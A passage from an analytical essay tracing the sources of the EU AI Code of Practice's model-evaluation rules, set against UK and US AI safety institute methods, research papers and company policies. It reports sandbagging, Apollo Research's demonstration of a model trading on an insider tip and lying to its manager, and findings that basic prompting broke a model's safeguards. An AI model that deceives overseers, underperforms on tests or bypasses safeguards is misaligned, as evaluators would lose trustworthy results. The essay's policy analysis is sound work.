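In February 2023, while she was at OpenAI, Leung helped organise a one-day workshop on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues thank its participants for discussions that fed into their paper. Leung, later one of the people who ran the UK institute's technical work, had therefore been developing these ideas before the institute existed. Christiano came from the Alignment Research Center, the home of ARC Evals. Their involvement is an obvious reason for any resemblance between the institutes' methods and the paper.

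Bengio's position is more ambiguous. The international report linked him only to people at the UK institute. But the UK government had also appointed him and Christiano to the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute's forerunner, in September 2023. That supports the parallel development view, because a future drafter was advising the British side from the start. But British experience could equally have reached him through the board.

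Anka Reuel, another vice-chair, isn't an author of any of the five research papers. Robert Trager didn't draft the code, but he and Marta Ziosi both worked at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

Overlapping authorship among the papers is a complication. Benjamin Bucknall is an author of three of the five, and Anderljung, Trager and Noam Kolt are each authors of two. Anderljung and colleagues also refer readers to Bucknall and Trager for the details of access. The papers on access are therefore closer to one body of advice than to several independent recommendations, so finding the same item in three of them adds little to finding it in one.

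Thirteen of the 21 people who wrote the May 2023 paper worked for AI developers: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Crediting the experts with an idea therefore sometimes means crediting the companies' own staff.

### From ideas to working procedures

The main weakness of this view is that the papers' early publication dates don't show how their ideas reached the code. The drafters could have read the 2023 papers and written the rules from them. Or the institutes could have turned the papers' ideas into working procedures, which the drafters then copied. The papers came first in both cases, but the institutes shaped the code only in the second.

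The distinction matters because the papers give little detail on procedure. "Surface latent capabilities", for example, is one row in a table of desirable qualities. A team trying to do this must decide how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use, who checks the transcripts and when to stop trying to improve the score. The institutes had to settle these questions to run any tests, so the drafters could have copied their answers.

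The dates also fit this view imperfectly. Only two of the research papers came out before the UK institute opened. Anderljung and colleagues published theirs in the month it launched, and they describe the Frontier AI Taskforce as already established with £100 million in funding. They also cite a September 2023 *Financial Times* article about the UK's push for greater access to the inner workings of AI. British officials were therefore asking for deep access before that paper recommended it, and some of the ideas may have been theirs.

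A comparison of the papers with the final text shows where an intermediate source is most worth looking for.

| Subject | In the 2023 papers | In the code |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of elicitation | Prompting and fine-tuning to reveal hidden capabilities | At least as good as the elicitation that relevant misusers could manage |
| Version without safeguards | A "base model" | The version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" model |
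| The model's written reasoning | Absent from the lists of access | Access to chains-of-thought |
| Time for testing | Six months for leading models | At least 20 business days in most cases |
| Testers' qualifications | Expertise across many fields | For example, a PhD or three years' relevant work |

Some of these differences have ordinary explanations. Researchers had less reason to ask for a model's reasoning in 2023, because models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering only became common from late 2024. The change from "base" to "helpful-only" is more informative. A base model has had only its initial training and often doesn't follow instructions well, while developers train a helpful-only model to follow them but not to refuse. People who have tried to run long tests will usually prefer the helpful-only model. The drafters seem to have got the term from people with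 practical experience, who could have been at an institute, a company or an organisation such as METR.

Finding several of the details in the right-hand column in an earlier institute document would be strong evidence that the drafters copied its procedure.

Shared omissions could also be evidence of the institutes' influence. Bucknall and Trager, like Anderljung and colleagues, wanted access to "model families", sets of related models that differ in size or training, because comparing them helps researchers predict what later models will do. The code doesn't list model families. If the institutes also left them out of their requests but kept the other items, the drafters may have worked from the institutes' shorter list. This would be modest evidence, since model families are expensive to provide and the institutes and the drafters could each have dropped them for that reason.

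The drafts and the consultation record could show more about where the rules came from than the final text can. If a clause was already in the first draft in November 2024, and its wording is close to that of a 2023 paper, it probably came from the paper or its authors. If a clause began as a general principle and gained an institute's particular procedure soon after the institute published it, that would suggest the institute influenced it. The final chapter doesn't cite any of these research papers, so the lack of a citation is about as much evidence against direct borrowing from them as against borrowing from the institutes.

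## The case that the AI Act and company practice set the content

The EU would have needed rules for evaluating powerful models even if neither institute had existed. The AI Act of June 2024 made evaluation compulsory, and the leading developers were already testing their models and publishing safety policies. On this view, the drafters took their subjects from the Act and most of the detail from company practice. The code resembles the institutes' work because the institutes were testing the same companies' models for the same dangers.

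A fair test is how much of the code someone could have written from the Act and the companies' policies alone.

### What the Act supplies

Most of the evaluation rules come from Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, it requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, to identify and reduce systemic risks.

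A competent drafter could have written several of the code's evaluation rules from the AI Act and company practice, without a British or American example. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations and gives red-teaming as one example of a method. Appendix 3.3 extends adversarial testing to the developer's safeguards. The Act's duty to document explains why Measure 7.3 requires signatories to describe how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation in the Model Report they send to the AI Office.

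"Standardised protocols" was harder to turn into a rule because there was no European harmonised standard. Appendix 3.1 instead sets out the qualities of a sound evaluation: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. According to the glossary, a result has internal validity if it is as accurate as possible within the test. A developer can show this by, for example, repeating the test under different conditions or keeping the test questions out of the training data. A result has external validity if it is a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Researchers in many fields had used both terms for decades, so their use in the code is poor evidence for any of the three explanations.

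The Act and the code match most closely on which risks to look for. The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, help readers interpret the law but don't create duties by themselves. Recital 110 lists risks that "international approaches" had identified by the time lawmakers wrote the Act, and much of its wording reappears in the code's first appendix.

| Subject | Recital 110 | The code, Appendix 1 |
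|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered" | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" |
| Cyber-attacks | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling" |
| Physical systems | "the capacity to control physical systems" | "capabilities to control physical systems" |
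| What makes a risk grow | "model capabilities and model reach" | "Capability-dependent" and "reach-dependent" risks |
| Knock-on effects | "a chain reaction" | "chain reactions" |

Appendix 1.4, which lists the four risks that every signatory must assess, cites recital 110 of the AI Act and shares its distinctive wording. The recital was final before drafting of the code began. Together, these facts are very strong evidence that the list derives from the recital.

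Recital 110 of the AI Act also weakens part of the argument from shared experts. Eight dangerous capabilities appear in both the code and the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues. The recital covers roughly half of them: cyber-offence, weapons, self-replication and, in a phrase about "training other models", AI development. The code's drafters could have taken those from the Act, but they needed another source for long-horizon planning, deception and awareness of being tested, which the recital doesn't mention.

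Recital 110 doesn't cover how to run an evaluation, though, and contains no instructions for the drafters. The instruction to consider international approaches is in Article 56(1). Recital 116 repeats it and adds that codes should "reflect the state of the art". It also suggests inviting all providers of general-purpose models to take part, and consulting civil society and other experts where appropriate. It doesn't mention foreign governments' institutes.

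The institutes were still an obvious source for the drafters. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a Washington think tank's analysis of the first draft, lists AI safety institutes among the bodies that were working on common practices for governing powerful AI. It also describes the Act as inspired by the G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct, so a drafter who drew on the G7 code would have been following Article 56(1) just as much as one who copied an institute.

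The phrases "state of the art" and "international approaches" refer to material outside the Act, so a rule can derive from the Act and still be taken from an institute's practice. If the drafters had decided that the UK institute's way of eliciting a model's abilities was the state of the art, and copied it, the resulting clause would have come from both Article 55 and the institute.

### What the drafters added

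The Act gives less help with practical details.

| Subject | In the Act | Added by the code |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Evaluation "in particular" before a model first goes on the market | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| Elicitation | Tools reflecting the state of the art | Elicitation that at least matches what relevant misusers could manage |
| Documentation | A record of adversarial testing | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |
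| Outside testing | "Internal or independent external testing", as appropriate | External evaluators in addition to internal teams, with two exceptions |
| After release | Post-market monitoring | Free access for independent evaluators and a promise not to retaliate against them |

The additions are all consistent with the Act, but many alternatives would be too. For example, Article 55 contains no basis for choosing 20 business days over 10 or 60.

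Outside testing is the largest addition, and Article 55 doesn't require it. Recital 114 mentions it, but calls for testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which a developer could read as permission to do all testing in-house.

The drafters replaced that choice with a requirement to do both. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model in addition to their own teams, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. Among other conditions, it must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The second is for a signatory that searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business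 days, but couldn't appoint anyone qualified. That signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. In either case, the signatory must justify the absence of external evaluators in its Model Report.

The recital's phrase "as appropriate" left somebody to decide when outside testing is appropriate, and it seems reasonable to read the exceptions as the drafters' answer. This legal explanation shows why the drafters were free to write Appendix 3.5, but not why they made outside testing the default. The same recital would have supported a much weaker rule, such as one requiring outside testing only when a developer's own staff lacked the expertise.

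### The Commission's own power to evaluate

Article 92 gave the drafters another reason to think about outside testers. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself to check whether a developer is complying, if the documents it has obtained aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work and may request access to the model through an API (a software interface) or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses access.

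Under Article 92, the Commission starts the evaluation and chooses the experts, whereas Appendix 3.5 of the code leaves the signatory to choose its evaluators and have them finish before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for access to models among the enforcement actions that had to wait until August 2026, so the Commission couldn't use the power while experts were writing the code. Article 92 may have made outside evaluation a more natural thing to ask for, but it supplied very little of the code's evaluation rules. It doesn't list activations and gradients, set a minimum testing period or mention model versions without refusals.

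The European Commission filled some of these gaps shortly before its powers began. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, allows the Commission to request access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), to the infrastructure hosting the model, and to anything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logging that would track the evaluation. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract between the expert and a developer in at least the previous 12 months.

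The regulation came a year after the code, so it can't have been a source for it, but one phrase suggests that some wording in the regulation came from the code. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators to have "internal and external information security protocols", and the regulation uses the same six words in its test for experts. Commission staff were presumably consulting the code when they wrote that clause, although both texts could have taken the phrase from an older procurement document. Even the Commission, working directly from Article 92, seems to have needed a second source for the details. The shared phrase also gives a rough idea of how closely the code would have to match an institute document for the match to count as distinctive.

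### What the companies were already doing

Company practice is the obvious candidate for that second source in the code. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the UK institute opened. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three tie stronger safeguards to a model's level of dangerous capability.

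Commitment 1 of the code requires each signatory to have much the same kind of policy, called a "Safety and Security Framework". For the risks in Appendix 1.4, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models have not reached. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would need and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. The UK institute is an unlikely source for this structure, because it took no responsibility for decisions to release a model and had no need for a policy on when to stop.

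Other wording in the code also comes from developers. Measure 7.1 requires a signatory to provide its instructions on how a model should behave. The drafters note that the document containing them is "often known as a 'model specification'", and only a company that trains models has much reason to write one.

These matches are good evidence that companies influenced the chapter as a whole. They are weaker evidence that companies influenced the evaluation rules, because a framework mainly sets out what a company will do once it has a test result. A framework can commit a company to testing whether a model helps with biological weapons without specifying how many attempts the model gets or who inspects the transcripts.

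Leading developers had also jointly and publicly accepted outside testing by the time the drafting began. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which covers external evaluations, dates from 21 May 2024, almost six months before the first draft of the code. The government had added more companies to the list by February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, so a company could sign them and use outside testers for one model but not for the next. Appendix 3.5 mostly rules this out for models that are more capable than their predecessors.

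Evidence from after the code is harder to use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compares eight developers' practices with the elicitation rules in the code's Appendix 3.2. The practices it records include varying how much computation a model can use on a test, for example through flexible output limits in cybersecurity evaluations, and reporting whether a model succeeded at least once in five attempts on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both fit the code's instruction to adapt "test-time compute". But the comparison and some of the models in it, such as GPT-5, came out after the code. Companies may already have been testing this way, or the code may have changed what they did or reported.

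### Best practice and the state of the art

The code's glossary gives the companies a formal role in defining best practice. The Future of Life Institute's copy defines "best practice" as the methods "accepted amongst providers" of these models as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under this definition, a method qualifies if providers accept it, whatever the institutes or the AI Office think.

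That supports the company explanation less than it seems to, because the main evaluation rules set a different standard. They require "at least" the state of the art, which the glossary places beyond best practice, at the forefront of "relevant research, governance, and technology". Measure 3.2 sets this level for evaluations in general and Appendix 3.2 for elicitation. On paper, then, the drafters asked for more than the developers had agreed among themselves. "Governance" is also broad enough to include work by a government institute.

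Company practice has more influence over clauses that require only what is "appropriate". The glossary allows a signatory to meet that standard through best practice if this is enough to assess or reduce the risk. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators get access to gradients and other internals "as appropriate", so a signatory that gives them less could point to what other developers accept. The AI Office could disagree, since the method also has to be suitable and necessary for its purpose. Still, the qualifier gives companies some say over what the access rule means, whoever first suggested the list. One would also expect lobbying over the drafts to have produced qualifiers like this.

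### Institute practice inside company practice

The company explanation has a further problem when it comes to outside testing, because some of the companies' outside testers were the institutes.

If a developer built a version of its model without refusals for the UK institute and later also offered it to private testers, the code's drafters could reasonably have recorded this as industry practice.

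The Seoul commitments are a milder example. The entry for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, describes them as an announcement on behalf of the British and South Korean governments. So the government that ran the UK institute helped produce the main joint statement of what companies do voluntarily. This doesn't show that the commitments were the institute's work, but it makes them hard to treat as purely a company source.

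Company practice from before the spring of 2024 can't have absorbed much from the UK institute's tests of unreleased models. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wide release and before the UK institute existed, so developers didn't learn from the institutes that outsiders could test an unreleased model. Government testing also started slowly. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems for testing before release, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK institute that access.

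The overlap is more plausible from the second half of 2024, when the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and drafting of the code began. If the first company document to describe a practice comes from a developer whose model an institute had just tested, the practice could have originated with either the developer or the institute. Only the institute's own account of what it asked for could help show which.

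## How the model evaluation rules compare with the institutes' methods

The institutes published several accounts of how they test models, most of them before the code was final. The oldest, the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (9 February 2024), lists the kinds of test the institute planned to run and the risks it would look for. The institute kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from using them to manipulate the results, so a reader could have copied only the categories of tests and risks.

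The UK AI Safety Institute explained much more about its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published on 24 October 2024, three weeks before the code's first draft. Its staff described how they bring out a model's abilities, score its answers and check their own work. They wrote that they wanted to start a conversation and weren't offering "robust recommendations".

The main American text is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, which the US institute wrote as a voluntary guide for developers. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) dates the guide's first public draft to July 2024. NIST released the second on 15 January 2025, between the code's second and third drafts (NIST, 2025). According to a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal,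 the guide's second draft added two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. The appendices came out too late to be a published source for the code's first two drafts, but some of the advice in the main text may be older. The guide covers only deliberate misuse, so the code's drafters would have found little in it about models that act against their users' wishes.

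The UK institute also published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025, a month before the code's third draft. Its elicitation protocol of July 2025 and NIST's evaluation guidance of 2026 were published too late to be sources for the code, although the protocol may describe methods that staff had used for some time. By then, the code could also have influenced the institutes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the chapter might indicate the norms that shape expectations of AI developers worldwide.

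Most of the code's evaluation rules have a counterpart in at least one institute document, but few of the matches are distinctive.

| Provision of the code | Closest institute passage | Date | Distinctive? | Earlier source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2: list of methods | UK AI Safety Institute: question sets, tasks, red-teaming, uplift studies | October 2024 | No | Yes, for red-teaming and task-based tests |
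| Measure 3.2: open-ended testing | UK AI Safety Institute: red-teaming that starts from a broad goal | October 2024 | No | Yes, Anderljung and colleagues |
| Appendix 3.1: internal validity | NIST: keep test data out of training | January 2025 | No | Yes, ordinary scientific practice |
| Appendix 3.1: external validity | NIST: compare results with real-world use | January 2025 | No | Yes, ordinary scientific practice |
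| Appendix 3.1: reproducibility | NIST: describe each test in enough detail to repeat it | January 2025 | No | Yes, ordinary scientific practice |
| Appendix 3.2: matching misuse actors | NIST: the "elicitation capabilities" of threat actors | January 2025 | Partly | Not in the 2023 papers |
| Appendix 3.2: model deception | UK AI Safety Institute: systems "manipulated to fail" tests | October 2024 | No | Yes, Shevlane and colleagues |
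| Appendix 3.3: safeguards under attack | NIST: red-team the safeguards | January 2025 | No | Yes, Article 55 of the AI Act |
| Appendix 2.2: models no riskier than a reference model | NIST: comparison with a better-understood model | January 2025 | Partly | Possibly company policies |
| Measure 3.5: protection and access for outside evaluators | NIST: safe harbour and models with fewer safeguards | January 2025 | Partly | Yes, Longpre and colleagues, for the safe harbour |
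| Measure 7.3: five random samples | NIST: a representative subset of the test data | January 2025 | No | None known |

### Methods and open-ended testing

Measure 3.2 lists eight examples of evaluation methods: question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming and other adversarial testing, human uplift studies, model organisms, simulations, and proxy evaluations for classified materials. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a dangerous trait so they can study it.

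By February 2024, the UK institute planned to use three of these methods: question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies. In one early exercise, its staff tracked models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions and found that it rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. By October, the institute was describing its automated tests as "question-answer sets and longer task-based evaluations", the same two methods that come first in Measure 3.2's list. This is slight evidence of borrowing, because evaluators commonly used both terms.

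Other features of the list in Measure 3.2 suggest that the drafters didn't copy it from the October paper. The list includes model organisms, which the paper doesn't mention, so the drafters had at least one other source. The paper also covers tests of AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools with little supervision, and the institute had a team for them. Measure 3.2 doesn't mention agents by name, although Zacherl, one of the drafters, had helped to build that team. "Task-based evaluations" probably covers them, but someone copying the British list would probably have kept the heading for agents.

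The drafters also left out almost everything about how to run the tests. For uplift studies, NIST advises recruiting participants whose expertise matches that of the likely attacker, and testing their skills beforehand instead of relying on their own account. Participants need time to get used to the model, and the groups with and without it must not share information. The study should be large enough to rule out a worrying effect. NIST also suggests examining the best performers closely, since a few very successful novices could be dangerous even if the average improvement is small.

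An early British project shows why the group without the model matters. Trail of Bits, a security company, divided a cyber-attack into separate tasks for the UK AI Safety Institute and scored models on each against expert performance. The project didn't measure how people would have done without a model, as the institute acknowledged in its February 2024 account, so it couldn't show how much a model would have added. Measure 3.2 only names the method, so a signatory that wanted to meet its "state-of-the-art" standard might well turn to NIST's advice. That would be influence on how companies follow the code, not on what the drafters wrote.

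Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing, and the UK AI Safety Institute did something similar in one of its two kinds of expert red-teaming. In scenario-based probing, the expert checks whether a model will help with steps set in advance, such as those of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, the expert starts with an aim like "make a lot of money" and explores how far the model can get. Goal-based probing would suit the code's purpose of finding the boundaries of a model's capabilities. But Anderljung and colleagues had called for the same sort of exploration a year earlier, so the drafters could have got the idea without the institute.

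The wording is closer in Measure 3.3, on risk modelling. The UK AI Safety Institute wrote that it was mapping "pathways to harm through a systematic process of risk modelling". Samwald and colleagues define risk modelling as a "structured process aimed at specifying pathways" through which a risk could materialise. NIST's equivalent is a "threat profile". The drafters explain that they avoided the more common term "threat modelling" because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, a reason that doesn't depend on the UK institute's usage. "Risk modelling" is also a familiar term in finance and insurance. Still, the UK institute's paper came out three weeks before the first draft and has both the term and a very similar definition, which is better evidence of influence than anything in the list of methods.

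### Validity and reproducibility

Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and the glossary suggests ways to show each. Most of its suggestions for internal validity are ordinary statistical advice, such as using large enough samples and controlling for other factors that could explain a result (confounding variables).

The UK institute had followed that last piece of advice in a test of career guidance, reported in its February 2024 paper. Its staff told a model about a teenager interested in French and history, and changed only the parents' wealth. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. Since nothing else changed, wealth must explain the gap. The test is a good example of internal validity, but social scientists would normally design such a test the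 same way.

The UK AI Safety Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024) reports that staff scored models on whether they complied with harmful requests, gave correct answers and completed tasks. Staff sometimes used a language model as the grader and, where necessary, compared its marks with those of human graders on a subset of the answers. The code's glossary recommends avoiding bias in human labelling, for example by reporting how often annotators agree. Neither text contains a detail on scoring that could have come only from the other.

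Two of the UK institute's more unusual precautions are missing from the code. The first guards against overfitting. A tester who keeps adjusting prompts until a model does well on certain tasks, then reports its score on those tasks, will overestimate its ability. The UK AI Safety Institute therefore used one set of tasks for adjusting prompts and another for the final score. The code's glossary mentions separating test data from training data and respecting "canary strings", unusual markers that help developers keep test files out of a training set. These measures stop a model from learning the answers in advance, which is the problem NIST also addresses, but they don't clearly deal with a tester who has tuned the prompts too closely to the test.

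The code omits the second precaution, preregistration. Before it receives a model, the institute writes down and reviews its methods, its scoring and the form its results will take. This is a well-known protection against choosing a flattering analysis afterwards, so a drafter working closely from the October paper might have included it. The omission is still only mild evidence against the view that the institute's practice shaped the code. The institute adopted preregistration partly because outside testers have so little time before a release, while the code's rules apply mainly to developers' own teams, who can start earlier.

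The code and the institutes also differ on external validity, meaning whether test results hold in real use. The code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. NIST suggests comparing test results with what people have done with similar models already on the market, which is harder but would show whether the test predicts real use. The UK institute wanted its automated tests to correlate with red-teaming and uplift studies, and warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone. The code doesn't adopt either institute's way of measuring the gap between tests and real use.

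NIST wants each evaluation described in enough detail for someone to repeat it, including the prompts and model settings. For reproducibility, the glossary suggests giving the AI Office the test data, code and elicitation techniques, or using publicly available tools. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* announced the release of one such tool, Inspect, on 10 May 2024, with the promise of "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". The drafters didn't give Inspect as an example, although they gave the RAND report as one for security.

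### Elicitation that matches the attacker

Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum standards for elicitation. A signatory must match the elicitation capabilities of the "misuse actors" in its risk scenario, and it must match how people are expected to use the model, including the software and tools around it.

The papers from 2023 recommended prompting and fine-tuning but, unlike both institutes, didn't compare the evaluator with an attacker. The UK AI Safety Institute aimed to adapt its efforts to the risk, using more specialised elicitation where it was worried about "motivated and well-resourced malicious actors". It admitted that it was far from finding the limit of what such people could achieve. NIST told evaluators to consider whether an attacker could put in more effort or resources than they had, and to account for any gap when interpreting the results.

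Suppose the scenario of concern involves a team that can fine-tune a model on private data and build its own tools, but the evaluator has only tried careful prompting. NIST's guidance would allow the evaluator to report the score with a warning that the real danger is probably greater. The evaluation would not meet the code's requirements, though, because the signatory has to match what the team could do, which is a stricter standard than either institute's.

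NIST's main guidance also recommends leaving a "margin of safety" between the risk a developer has estimated and the risk it might face, because attackers may learn new ways to enhance the model or get round its safeguards after release. Measure 4.1 of the code requires a "safety margin" that takes account of later improvements in capability, under-elicitation and the failure of mitigations. The code therefore has a form of NIST's remedy for imperfect testing as well as its own minimum standard. But engineers used safety margins long before anyone tested language models, so the idea could easily have reached both texts independently.

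The closest match in wording in the evaluation rules is the phrase "elicitation capabilities". Elicitation is normally done by evaluators, but NIST's appendix on chemical and biological misuse applies the phrase to threat actors, giving building tools and fine-tuning on private datasets as examples. The code also applies it to misuse actors. This could be a coincidence, since specialists thinking about attackers might naturally choose the same phrase. If drafters who had read the appendix had a 20% chance of choosing it and those who hadn't had an 8% chance, the likelihood ratio of 2.5 would raise a 50% probability of transfer to about 71%.

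The match's value as evidence of influence depends heavily on dates, because the appendix was new in January 2025. If the code's draft of 19 December 2024 already contained the phrase, the appendix can't be its published source. The UK institute's earlier paper could still have supplied the idea, but not the wording.

The list of elicitation techniques is less informative about influence, because any evaluator would have named the items that the code and the institutes share. Prompt engineering, fine-tuning and scaffolding (software built around a model to extend what it can do) appear in the code and in both institutes' documents. The UK institute also tried to break safeguards and adjusted settings such as temperature, which controls how predictable a model's output is. The code lists neither as an elicitation technique, but it adds adjustments to test-time compute and rate limits.

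### Models that underperform on purpose

Appendix 3.2 also covers sandbagging, and the glossary's definition of deception includes a model that notices it is being evaluated and deliberately does worse.

The closest the UK AI Safety Institute's October paper comes to describing sandbagging is a concern that AI systems "might be manipulated to fail specific evaluation tasks in future". That wording suggests that a person has tampered with the model, whereas sandbagging is the model's own behaviour. A developer could train a model to fail a chemistry test without the model having any tendency to deceive. The 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues comes closer because it discusses a model that pretends to be safe.

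The UK AI Safety Institute knew that models could deceive people. For the Bletchley summit in 2023, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, built a simulation in which a language model traded shares for a fictional company. Although the model had information that insider trading was illegal, it acted on an insider tip 70% of the time and often lied about it when its manager asked. The institute presented this as a single demonstration that didn't show how often models would behave that way in real use. Zacherl or another drafter could have drawn on this kind of work, but nothing in the sandbagging clause is specific to it.

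### Testing safeguards under attack

Under Appendix 3.3, the more a signatory relies on a safeguard to keep the risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard against jailbreaks and other attacks.

The UK institute had published findings in February 2024 that gave good reason for such a rule. Working with Faculty AI, a British company, it found that users could immediately break a model's safeguards with basic prompting and get help with a task that had both harmless and harmful uses. More sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours. The institute listed safeguards as a separate area of work, but described only in general terms how it would test them.

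NIST supplied the procedure, in which a developer sets a red team a specific goal, decides how to measure success, and gives the team at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. The developer then compares the team's expertise, time and resources with those of a likely attacker. If the team is weaker, the developer can compensate by making the task easier, for instance by splitting it into parts or giving the team more access. NIST also advises developers to consider different levels of access, from an ordinary API to the model's parameters, and to test the model with and without its safeguards.

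The code doesn't include these steps. It tells signatories to consider how far their safeguards work as planned, how far people have bypassed or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The last point slightly resembles NIST's advice to consider jailbreak information that may become public. Otherwise the two texts share a subject that Article 55 had already made compulsory, and the drafters didn't adopt the details that would have made the match distinctive. The UK institute's safeguards principles of February 2025 covered the same subject, so a change to this clause in the code's third draft would be worth comparing with them.

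### "Proxy evaluations for classified materials"

The last method listed in Measure 3.2, "proxy evaluations for classified materials", is the measure's oddest item. Such a specialised phrase might reveal a source.

The method helps developers test models when the relevant information is secret. Governments classify some information about nuclear weapons, for example, so most of a developer's staff can't legally see it, and they can't write a test that includes it or mark a model's answers against it. Instead, they can use an unclassified test that requires similar knowledge and treat the result as an indication of how the model would do on a test that includes the classified information.

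Both institutes had written about proxies, but mainly as a way to make testing safe rather than to protect classified information. The UK AI Safety Institute noted that testing a capability for large-scale harm directly would be dangerous, so it might use proxies and have experts check that they were appropriate. NIST describes a "safe proxy" task, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a harmless biological agent with similar properties to a dangerous one. Such a proxy prevents accidents, so it would be useful even if all the information involved were public. It doesn't address secrecy, which can be a problem even when a test is physically safe, as with a written question about warhead design whose answer might be classified.

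The shared word "proxy" is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the institutes used it in other ways. NIST uses "proxy model" to mean a model already in use whose capabilities resemble those of a new one. The UK institute used the same term for an earlier model that it could test in place of one about to be released.

A government institute with security-cleared staff could write and mark a classified test itself. It would need a proxy for the classified material mainly to share the test with a company or publish the results. A developer without cleared staff would need one more often. NIST expects companies to lack some of this information, and describes US government bodies giving them suitable threat profiles. This makes a private company, or a government agency working with one, at least as likely a source as the UK institute.

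Measure 7.7 of the code also fits the company explanation. It lets signatories redact a Model Report if national security laws require it, so Samwald and colleagues must have expected some companies to hold information they couldn't legally give to the AI Office. Developers could have raised both issues in their workshops with the chairs.

Neither the UK institute's October 2024 paper nor NIST's main guidance names anyone who had used a proxy for classified material before 2025, and the drafters don't either. The phrase suggests that someone familiar with national security testing advised the drafters, but it doesn't show who employed that person. It is little better than a generic match as evidence for transfer. It would be much stronger evidence if an institute document from 2024 described an unclassified substitute for a secret test.

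### Closer matches elsewhere in the chapter

Some of the better matches are in provisions on when evaluation is necessary or who may do it after release. For example, Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life, with deeper assessment depending on the results. The UK AI Safety Institute had described three tiers of testing, starting with "Light (automated)" and moving to more intensive work if the results were worrying. NIST also recommends starting with cheap tests. But anyone with a limited budget would probably do the same, so this resemblance is only slightly stronger evidence of influence than a generic one.

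A more specific rule exempts models from outside testing if they are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. NIST gives a comparable example in which evaluators have already tested model A in laboratory uplift studies. If model B does significantly worse than A on questions about solving laboratory problems, B's developer might conclude that its risk is manageable.

The reasoning is the same, but NIST's example requires B to be significantly worse, whereas under the code an equal score can be enough. The code also lets signatories use as the reference a model that was on the market before the chapter was published, provided they know enough about it and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Nobody has to have tested that model in a laboratory. These looser conditions would appeal to companies, which have an interest in not repeating expensive tests, and company policies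 could have been the source for both texts. The example is in NIST's chemical and biological appendix, so here too it matters whether the code's drafters had written the exemption before January 2025.

NIST's guide also makes the institutes a more plausible source of the promise not to retaliate against evaluators. The institutes had little need of such protection for their own tests, but NIST wrote the guide for developers, and its second draft recommends a safe harbour. Developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts, provided the researchers followed a published policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. NIST adds that developers could give vetted outsiders access to models with fewer safeguards for red-teaming after release.

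Measure 3.5 of the code contains all of these elements, and it also applies after release. Longpre and colleagues had proposed the legal and technical protection in 2024, and Anderljung and colleagues had asked for access to models without safeguards in 2023. The drafters could have combined the two proposals themselves, as NIST may have done, but NIST had put them together in a single practice six months before the final code. Its guide is therefore a more likely source for this provision than for most of the evaluation rules. If the guide did influence the drafters, it would have been through the published text, since none of their official biographies mentions work for the US institute.

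### Five random samples

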